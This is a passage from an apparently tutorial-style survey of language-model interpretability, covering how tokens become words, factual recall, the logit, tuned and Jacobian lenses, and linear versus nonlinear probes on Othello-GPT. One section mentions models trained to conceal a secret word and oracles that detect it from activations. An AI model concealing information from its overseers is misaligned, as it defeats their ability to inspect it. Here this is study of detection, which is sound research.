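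At the last token, accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and peaked at 89% at layer 13. One position earlier, at the second-to-last token of the longer words, it reached only 61%.

Kaplan and colleagues split words that normally have a single token, splitting "cats" into "ca" and "ts", for example, to see which word the model had recognised. The vocabulary has a starting vector for "cats", so they could check whether the activation at "ts" was closer to that vector than to any other. The match rate was high from layer 8 onwards and peaked at more than 80% at layer 15. It then declined, possibly because the activation was turning into a prediction of the next token. For words with a typo, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

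Words without a token of their own have no starting vector to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at the word's last token and put it in place of the X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's activation worked.

This result changes how to interpret token erasure. By the end of the same model's early layers, a linear probe can no longer detect the earlier tokens, but the model can often still produce all of them from the last activation. That activation identifies the word, and the model can produce the tokens from it.

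The model seems to assemble a word from its tokens in two steps. Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the one before it in the first two or three layers, and this attention then dropped by up to 90%. The MLP blocks then add a vector for the whole word. To test whether these additions matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", looked for MLP outputs at "ing" that matched "eating", and removed them. The removals affected only about 5% of the layers, but the share of words they could identify from the activation fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

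Some of that fall is built into the experiment, because it used the same comparison with starting vectors to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the result. A second test avoids this problem by measuring how often the model could name the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. The model was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to 74% when random MLP outputs were removed, and to 41% when the ones that matched the country were removed. The model therefore uses the assembled vector to answer.

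### From the name to the answer

A model predicts the next token from the last position, so to continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to get information about the company to that position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how this happens in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

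Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it between chosen positions. Attention gives each pair of positions a score and converts the scores into weights. Setting a pair's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so no information moves from the earlier position to the later one at that layer. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), since the information might otherwise pass through the layer before or after.

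Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject.

With depth, the vector at the subject's last token comes to contain much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding to list the 50 vocabulary tokens that scored highest for this vector, then measured what share of them appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share rose with depth to nearly 50%, compared with 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Most of the increase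 came from the early MLP blocks. In GPT-2 XL, removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks lowered the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

In the final step, attention carries one of these facts to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output at the last position favoured the answer over every other token in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts. The output of the MLP blocks did so for 31%. At the subject itself, the answer ranked only about thousandth among tokens on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent fact.

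The blocking experiment is the strongest evidence for this account because it measures how blocking changes the model's prediction. The other results depend on projecting vectors onto the vocabulary, which is approximate, especially in early layers.

Both models are old, and the split of roles between attention and the MLP blocks doesn't hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened separately on the two components in several model families. It confirmed the importance of the early MLP blocks in GPT-type models, but in models based on Qwen, factual recall depended more on attention. This difference doesn't contradict the idea that facts gather at the subject's last token. The sharp change at that position in the Llama models fits this idea, although token erasure alone doesn't show that facts have replaced the token information.

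### Choosing where to read

Researchers usually label an activation with the token at its position, which is misleading once the model has combined that token with others. For example, when "Wales" is part of a person's name or title, a probe for "mentions a country" could give a positive result at that token in layer 2 and a negative one in layer 6. Both results could be reasonable, because the vector represents a country in the earlier layer and a person in the later one.

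For a name or a word split into several tokens, the last token is usually the best one to probe, which is why *Model Internal Sleuthing* used it. In a decoder, the first token can be useless. At "Diana", the model has not yet processed "Princess of Wales", so the activation is the same as if the text were about the Roman goddess. For the answer to a factual question, the last position of the prompt is better than the subject, but only after the layers where attention has moved the fact there. Experiments on the truth of whole statements often use the final punctuation mark.

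The right information can also arrive at the wrong position. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The model could answer each half separately but got only 20% of the combined questions right. It can identify the company as Microsoft only at the end, after it has processed "The current CEO of", and a decoder can't pass information back to earlier tokens. Copying the last activation to the position just before the description of the company raised accuracy to 50%. There were only 46 questions, and the 50% is optimistic because a question counted as correct if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer.

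The number of tokens in a name can also mislead a probe. In Llama 2, Feucht and colleagues could identify the token before a one-token subject almost perfectly, but not the second-to-last token of a longer subject. Suppose most cities in a dataset have one-token names and most people have longer ones. A probe trained to separate cities from people could succeed just by detecting whether the previous token can still be identified. Using names with the same number of tokens in both classes removes this shortcut.

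## The next-word guess at each layer

A model applies its unembedding only after the last layer, but researchers can apply it at any layer to get token scores, as Geva and colleagues did at the last token of "Iron Man". At the last position of a prompt, these scores give a provisional guess at the next word. Repeating this at every layer should show where the guess stops changing, but the result depends heavily on how one converts the early layers' activations into token scores.

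### One prompt through 34 layers

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this method as the logit lens, after the technical name for the scores (logits):

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, W is the unembedding, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens needs no training or labels.

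The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt. Around the middle of the model, the favoured tokens include "been", "not" and "a", which fit grammatically after "has" but have nothing to do with spiders. "Spider" and "legs" appear among the top eight tokens after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

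"Spider" wouldn't make sense after "has", so it is unlikely to be a guess at the next word. The lens lists the words whose directions are strong in the activation, including words for concepts that the model may use only as intermediate steps toward its answer.

In the 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the guesses usually approached the final prediction gradually. After "model with 175", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma (the correct word was "billion"). Some simple predictions came surprisingly late, so the layer at which a guess settles is a poor measure of how hard the prediction is. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word became the top guess only in the last few layers.

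### Why it works, and where it fails

The logit lens works because layers add to a shared vector. The last activation is the sum

h(final) = h(ℓ) + the outputs of all later layers

and the lens sets those later outputs to zero. This gives a sensible result only if layer ℓ already stores "eight" along the direction that the unembedding reads as "eight". Nothing in the design guarantees it. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would lose no information but would make the lens print nonsense.

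nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Adding to a vector leaves the existing directions in place unless a layer actively changes them. Training also usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. One change of size 1 costs 1² = 1, but ten changes of size 0.1 cost only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

Some models don't follow these tendencies closely enough for the logit lens to work well. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which almost never happens in GPT-2. The same kind of chart can therefore show a developing prediction in one model and mostly repeat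 the input in another.

The lens also favours certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and a 12-billion-parameter one were only 0.0068 bits apart. If the lens gives a word too much probability at layer 10 on every text, a drop in that probability by layer 20 may reflect the lens's bias rather than a change in the model's prediction.

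### One learned map per layer

Belrose and colleagues' correction, the tuned lens, adds a translation step before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The matrix can convert an early layer's directions into those of the last layer. The vector stands in for the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and takes only 250 steps, during which the model itself stays frozen. It aims to minimise the KL divergence, in effect the distance in bits, between the lens's prediction and the model's final one.

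The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, and it was far less biased towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the example text, but the tuned lens did. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only slightly worse predictions, so the directions seem to change gradually from layer to layer. Translators trained on the original LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B.

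A learned map raises the same question that control tasks addressed for part-of-speech probes, which is whether the results reflect what the model represents or what the probe itself learned. Belrose and colleagues argued that their labels come from the model's own output, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. They also identified the directions that most affected the lens. Removing these directions from the model's activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

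This resolves part of the doubt. Training a lens to match the model's final prediction doesn't reward it for using knowledge the model lacks, but it does reward it for guessing the output before the model has computed it. If early activations reveal that a prompt asks for a planet's colour, "red" is a good guess even before the model has identified the planet.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer depended on identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. In the first third of the model, the lens's matrix A changed almost nothing, and its advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. An early prediction from the tuned lens therefore shows that the next word can be guessed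 at that layer, perhaps only from general word frequencies, but not that the model has settled on that word.

### Following small changes to the output

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens in July 2026. They based it on the effect that a small change in an early activation has on the final ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects: each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier one. Because it differs from text to text, they averaged it:

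J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over 1,000 texts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ at or after t. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Including later positions matters because a model often stores information that it won't use until several words later.

Averaging slopes can give a different result from fitting a map to the outcome. Suppose one entry of the activation, s, is 1 in the 10% of texts that are about spiders and 0 in the rest. The later layers keep s and also compute a new entry for "eight", which is 2s − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. This makes "eight" 1 for spider texts and 0 for the rest. A straight line fitted to these cases has a slope of 1, so it predicts "eight" as strongly as "spider". The Jacobian instead averages the slopes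 at each text, which are 2 for spider texts and 0 for the others, giving 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For "spider" itself, the slope is 1 everywhere. The J-lens therefore ranks "spider", which is already in the activation, above "eight", which the model has yet to compute.

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) similarly argues that the two methods differ because fitting a map captures whatever usually accompanies a concept by the end of the model, while a tiny change leaves no room for further processing.

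On the Mars prompt, the three lenses gave these results in Sonnet 4.5, with layers as percentages of depth:

| Lens | Applied before the unembedding | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" below 58%, later "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A map fitted to the final prediction | "red" from 38% onwards |
| J-lens | The average Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

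In the tutorial's Gemma example, the J-lens brought up "spiders" at layer 21, at least five layers before the logit lens.

### What the Jacobian lens is supposed to reveal

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word, such as "Mars", which appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. A lens was counted as recovering the word if the word ranked among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens came last.

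They then intervened on the directions they had found with the lens. When a prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, they swapped the activation's "spider" component for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Removing the logit lens's and tuned lens's directions also changed the output in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, though only about half as much, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in describing those two lenses as largely useless for interventions.

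In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction for each intermediate concept much as a difference-in-means probe does, by subtracting the average activation for all concepts from the average for that one. They split each direction into a part made of at most 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. So most of what a probe finds for a concept may have little to do with how the model uses that concept on a given task.

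The paper concludes from these and other experiments that models have a small set of representations that they can report, reason with and pass to many different computations. It compares this set to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the brain, but takes no position on whether models have experiences. This "workspace" spans roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers the J-lens gives mostly noise, and in later layers all three lenses converge on the next word.

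The boundaries are less certain than the interventions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that the early noise may be a failure of the lens, since a single average Jacobian has to summarise many layers there. To reduce this problem, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and calculates a separate average Jacobian for each. The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", for example, can appear only as two separate words.

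Nanda, whose group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. "France" and "Paris" might share a general French direction, so swapping the country would also directly change the city. In that case, both swaps should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which is evidence against a shared direction. On some prompts in Nanda's reproduction, however, the two swaps were about equally effective. He judged the lens useful for suggesting what a model is thinking about, but less useful for confirming it.

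### Did it fail on GPT-2?

Later in 2026, a self-described beginner posted a failed replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which have 12 and 24 layers. The main test took the model's final top-ranked token and measured how highly each lens ranked it at earlier layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

The original paper reports much the same result for Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-word prediction, and they attributed this to what it is designed to show. A second GPT-2 test, on the tokens one to five places further ahead, was closer to the lens's purpose, and the J-lens again did worse. However, a lens can correctly show that a text is about spiders without predicting which word comes three places later. Neither GPT-2 test checked whether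 the lens can detect an unspoken intermediate word, which is the main use the paper recommends it for.

The replication also used a different model, GPT-2, which is far smaller than any Claude model and may not carry out two-step reasoning at all. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication averaged over 30 texts, and later 150, instead of 1,000. That probably matters less, because in Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat the other two methods at finding intermediate words with as few as 10 texts. The details of the fitting had a large effect. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers of GPT-2 from about 8,300 to about 400. The replication is evidence against using the J-lens to read next-word guesses in small models, but it did not test the claim about intermediate words.

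*JLence*, an unreviewed personal reproduction, suggests that how the two lenses compare depends on model size. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched the final top token at least as often as the J-lens did. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens matched it more often, with 11% against the logit lens's 3% at layer 19. This lead is hard to reconcile with the Sonnet 4.5 result, although that comparison relied mainly on KL divergence, which accounts for all the probabilities. The reproduction also found no sign that removing the J-lens directions harms reasoning more than removing random ones in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

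The GPT-2 replication's most useful finding is that the correct token's rank can overstate how well a lens works. The final step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's score, and this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the correct token a median rank of 43 out of about 50,000, but this worsened to 910 when the fixed amount was removed. Most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from favouring common tokens, though it still did better than the J-lens after this correction.

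The same problem gave the J-lens misleadingly high scores when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J(ℓ). The J-lens scored best at seven of the 11 layers, but its top guesses across all 60 test prompts consisted of just nine different tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. A list of tokens sorted by frequency, the same for every prompt, would be a suitable baseline for any such score. Favoring common tokens is less likely to inflate scores on the tests with intermediate words, since "spider" and "Mars" are not common enough to rank highly by default.

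### Do models think in English?

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English. They gave the models prompts with one clear answer in another language, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English word "flower" had a higher probability than the Chinese word, which overtook it only near the final layer. They proposed that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that is independent of language but closer to English words than to words in other languages, and did not conclude that the models translate everything into English.

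The result depends on a lens that is biased toward some tokens, and that bias alone could produce the English words. A token's score is the product of the activation's length, the length of the token's row in the unembedding, and the cosine between them. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with both "flower" and its Chinese equivalent, but their rows have lengths of 1.5 and 1. The scores are 4.5 and 3, so the English word gets e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the probability of the Chinese one. Nanda raised this possibility about similar results from the J-lens. He added that translations of the same word probably have similar vectors anyway, so when one scores highly, the other will tend to as well.

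Interventions give stronger evidence that the English directions matter. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answers with the Chinese word for "big". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the components for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The model therefore uses something in these directions to produce its Chinese answer. But a concept shared by all languages would have the same effect if it lay close to the English word's direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model thinks in English or in concepts.

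English also isn't the favoured language in every model. When *JLence* asked a Qwen model in English what it was afraid of, the J-lens showed the Chinese word for "unknown" while the model answered "Darkness". Qwen's developers are Chinese, and Nanda expected such models to use a mixture of Chinese and English. This would fit the idea that the middle layers favour whichever languages were most common in training, though it is only one answer.

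### Asking for a sentence instead of a word

All three lenses return a list of tokens, which doesn't show how the concepts relate. The tokens "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a statement that some other animal has eight legs. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt so that the model can describe it in a sentence. An activation oracle is a language model trained specifically to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "Is the speaker lying?"

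An oracle can give a fluent answer that has no basis in the activation. It might also reconstruct the original text and answer from that, which would reveal nothing a person couldn't learn by reading the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, therefore tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to have a known secret, such as a word the model must not reveal. The text didn't contain the secret, so the oracle could get it only from the activations or by guessing. The oracles often succeeded, even though they had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way.

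This is a good test of whether oracles can work, but it doesn't verify an individual answer about a model whose secrets nobody knows. Gurnee and colleagues placed such methods at the expressive but riskier end of the range, because they can describe relations that a list of tokens can't but are more likely to make things up. It is safest to treat an oracle's answer as a hypothesis and test it by intervention.

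### What the layers do with their depth

The lenses suggest that a prediction develops gradually, and removing or rearranging layers is another way to check this. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. This is possible because deleting a layer removes only one addition to the shared vector, so the following layers still receive most of their usual input. The exception was the first layers, where these changes did much more harm.

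Lad and colleagues hypothesized that models process text in four stages, with gradual boundaries between them. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with split words. The next layers build up features of the text's topic and entities. In the second half, the model turns these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the choice by removing what is no longer needed.

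A layer can matter even if deleting it leaves average accuracy high, because most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a wide band of layers, most next-word predictions on ordinary text survived, but accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* whether deeper models use their extra layers for longer chains of reasoning. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half, and skipping them had little effect on later computations. The models did not appear to use more of their depth for questions with more steps. The researchers also fitted linear maps from a shallow model's activations to a deeper one's and found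 that layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. If so, layers in models of the same family should be compared by relative depth, and adding layers is an inefficient way to improve reasoning.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 computed intermediate results in sequence within a single pass. When it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because a model can work through three steps in order without using more layers for five steps than for three. One calculation in one large model also can't show how common such sequences are.

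*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes next-word prediction as guessing and then refining. In the early layers, the top guesses were mostly very common tokens, and later layers replaced more than 70% of them. The early-layer result needs caution because the study relied on the tuned lens. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens only through a constant that doesn't depend on the input, and such a constant would favour common tokens even if the model had made no guess.

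Their comparisons between kinds of words are harder to explain this way, at least in the later layers. On average, the models settled on their final prediction earliest when it was a function word such as "the" or "of". When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the models needed more layers to predict the first token than the rest, which are easier to predict once the answer has begun. On multiple-choice questions, the models narrowed the next token down to the answer letters within the first half of the layers, but chose between the letters only towards the end.

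## The Othello board and the choice between linear and nonlinear probes

The rules of a board game determine the true state after every move, so researchers can check every answer a probe gives. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody can say exactly what a model should keep track of at each token. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a model trained only on lists of moves would represent the board. Their linear probes failed and their nonlinear ones succeeded, so they concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Within months, a simpler explanation emerged, which was that they had trained the linear probes to predict the wrong property.

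### A model that never sees the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can change the colour of discs far away, so a disc's colour depends on later moves as well as on who placed it.

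Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and its input is the list of squares played so far. It receives no information about the rules, the discs or which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained model.

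Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes misclassified for the model trained on random games and for a model with random weights.

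| After layer | Linear | Nonlinear | Linear, random weights | Nonlinear, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 26.7 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 28.9 | 26.4 |

Training the model improved the linear probe's accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points, but it improved the nonlinear probe's by up to 24.5. The nonlinear probe's success therefore depended on something the model had learned.

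To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the model's activations. They chose a square, calculated how each entry of the activation affected the nonlinear probe's answer for that square, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the answer changed to a different colour. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise draw on information about the original board. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the model's most probable moves. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they used the model's top eight.

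Each wrong move counts as two errors, because an illegal move replaces a legal one. The average was 0.12 errors per board, so the model got every move right on at least 94% of the edited boards. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, and which therefore could not have appeared in training (0.06 errors, against 2.59 without the edit).

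### Mine and theirs

Nanda was suspicious of the nonlinear result because he expected models to store features as directions that the next layer can read with a weighted sum. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding a neuron in the sixth layer that seemed to change its meaning every turn. It responded when D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 was white on even-numbered moves. In both cases, D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

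This suggested different labels for the probe: "mine" for discs of the player to move, "theirs" for the opponent's, and "empty". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on these labels. The error was 9.1% after the first layer, 1.7% after the fourth and 0.4% after the seventh. These linear probes did better than the nonlinear probes for colour on the same model.

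The paper's notation seems to place the 9.1% before the first layer, where the activation contains only the latest move and its move number. That can't be right, because a probe at that point could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The paper's control with random weights is also hard to interpret, because its accuracy was about 35%, while always answering "empty" would be right about half the time.

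The linear probes also made editing simpler. To change a square from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations, without any step-by-step adjustment. These edits averaged 0.10 errors per board, about the same as with the older method. Edits that removed a disc averaged 0.02 errors, against 0.11 with the older method. The edits had to cover several layers to work reliably. Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

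The labels "mine" and "theirs" suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. A neuron that detects "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" identifies C0 as a legal move, whether black or white is playing. If the model labelled pieces as black and white instead, it would need two versions of every such neuron.

### Why no straight line finds the colour

Let o be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour c, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product:

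c = o × p

For example, if white is to move (−1) and the disc is the opponent's (−1), the product is +1, so the disc is black. The table arranges the four combinations like a plot, with o on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis.

| | o = −1 (theirs) | o = +1 (mine) |
|---|---|---|
| **p = +1 (black to move)** | White | Black |
| **p = −1 (white to move)** | Black | White |

Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on whether two values match. A linear probe gives each point the score w₁o + w₂p + b. For each colour, the scores of its two points add up to 2b because the other terms cancel. A working probe would need a positive sum for black and a negative sum for white, which is impossible because the sums are equal. The difference in means also fails, since both colours average to (0, 0). But the owner is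 the first coordinate, so a vertical line separates "mine" from "theirs".

A single hidden layer with two units is enough to calculate the colour:

c = ReLU(o + p) + ReLU(−o − p) − 1

If o and p match, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the other is 0, giving +1. If they differ, both terms are 0, giving −1. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this.

The pattern also explains the size of the linear probe's error. On average, about half of the squares are occupied, and a linear probe can easily detect which ones, since that depends only on which moves have been played. A probe that identifies the empty squares but guesses the colours of the others gets half of the occupied squares wrong, or about a quarter of the board. The linear probe's observed error rate of 20% to 23% is only slightly better.

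Nanda also tested the two players' turns separately, and the results fit the same explanation. On black's turns, p is always +1, so the colour equals the owner. A linear probe trained only on those turns identified colours almost perfectly, and it worked reasonably well on white's turns once he reversed its answers.

### What the nonlinear probe got right

Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026) shows students the Othello paper as an example of a mistake and asks, "What is wrong with this?" Bau, whose group runs the course, co-wrote the Othello paper. The paper was wrong to conclude that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", but not wrong to use a nonlinear probe.

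Someone who had used only linear probes for colour would have concluded that the model didn't represent the board. The nonlinear probe showed that the information was there, and edits based on that probe showed that the model used it. Researchers rarely know in advance which categories a model uses, so a nonlinear probe is useful for a first search because it can find information even when their labels don't match those categories. This is a practical application of Pimentel and colleagues' argument that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the information present.

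The objection, as with part-of-speech tags, is that a more powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself. In the extreme case that Nanda describes, a large network used as a probe could extract the list of moves from the activation and compute the board from them. Li and colleagues' random-weight control makes this unlikely for their small probe, which got 26% of the squares wrong on the random model. The control isn't conclusive, because a trained model might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to use. High selectivity would not have revealed the problem either, since the probe had combined two real features into a third rather than memorising anything.

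A linear probe leaves less room for this. When it succeeds, it also gives a direction that researchers can add to an activation, compare with a neuron's weights or trace back to the layer that produced it. For example, Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer already records whether each square is occupied or empty, which raises a probe's accuracy on that distinction from 76.8% to 98.9%.

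The choice of label is also a problem for the claim that models store features linearly. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model of gravity that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The representation is linear if the label is squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, but nonlinear if the label is distance. If researchers can keep changing labels until a linear probe works, the claim becomes hard to refute. This worry is small for Othello because one relabelling worked for all the squares, fits the rules of the game and allowed successful edits.

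A linear probe can also miss how directions relate to one another. It finds a separate direction for each square and owner, which doesn't show that F5 and F6 are neighbours. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds these directions from one set of vectors for squares and another for disc states, combined by a shared matrix. They could recover the ordinary linear probes from the new probe's parameters, and its vectors for squares reflected the layout of the board. The directions found in 2023 may therefore be projections of a more structured representation.

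### Many rules for particular squares

Knowing that the model represents the board doesn't explain how it computes the board state. Othello-GPT seems to rely largely on many rules for particular squares, whereas a person might apply one general rule for flipping discs to every move. One neuron in its second layer roughly follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not by whom, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the model then have to correct it.

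Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its output from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in output for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may use longer rules, or none that a short tree can express.

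To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that detect one pattern making a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. They compared boards where that pattern made the move legal with boards where a different pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.062 when the pattern was present and 0.031 when a different one made the move legal. It dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group of cases, compared with 0.8% of the second. The rules therefore describe a real effect, but the model usually has other ways of finding the same move.

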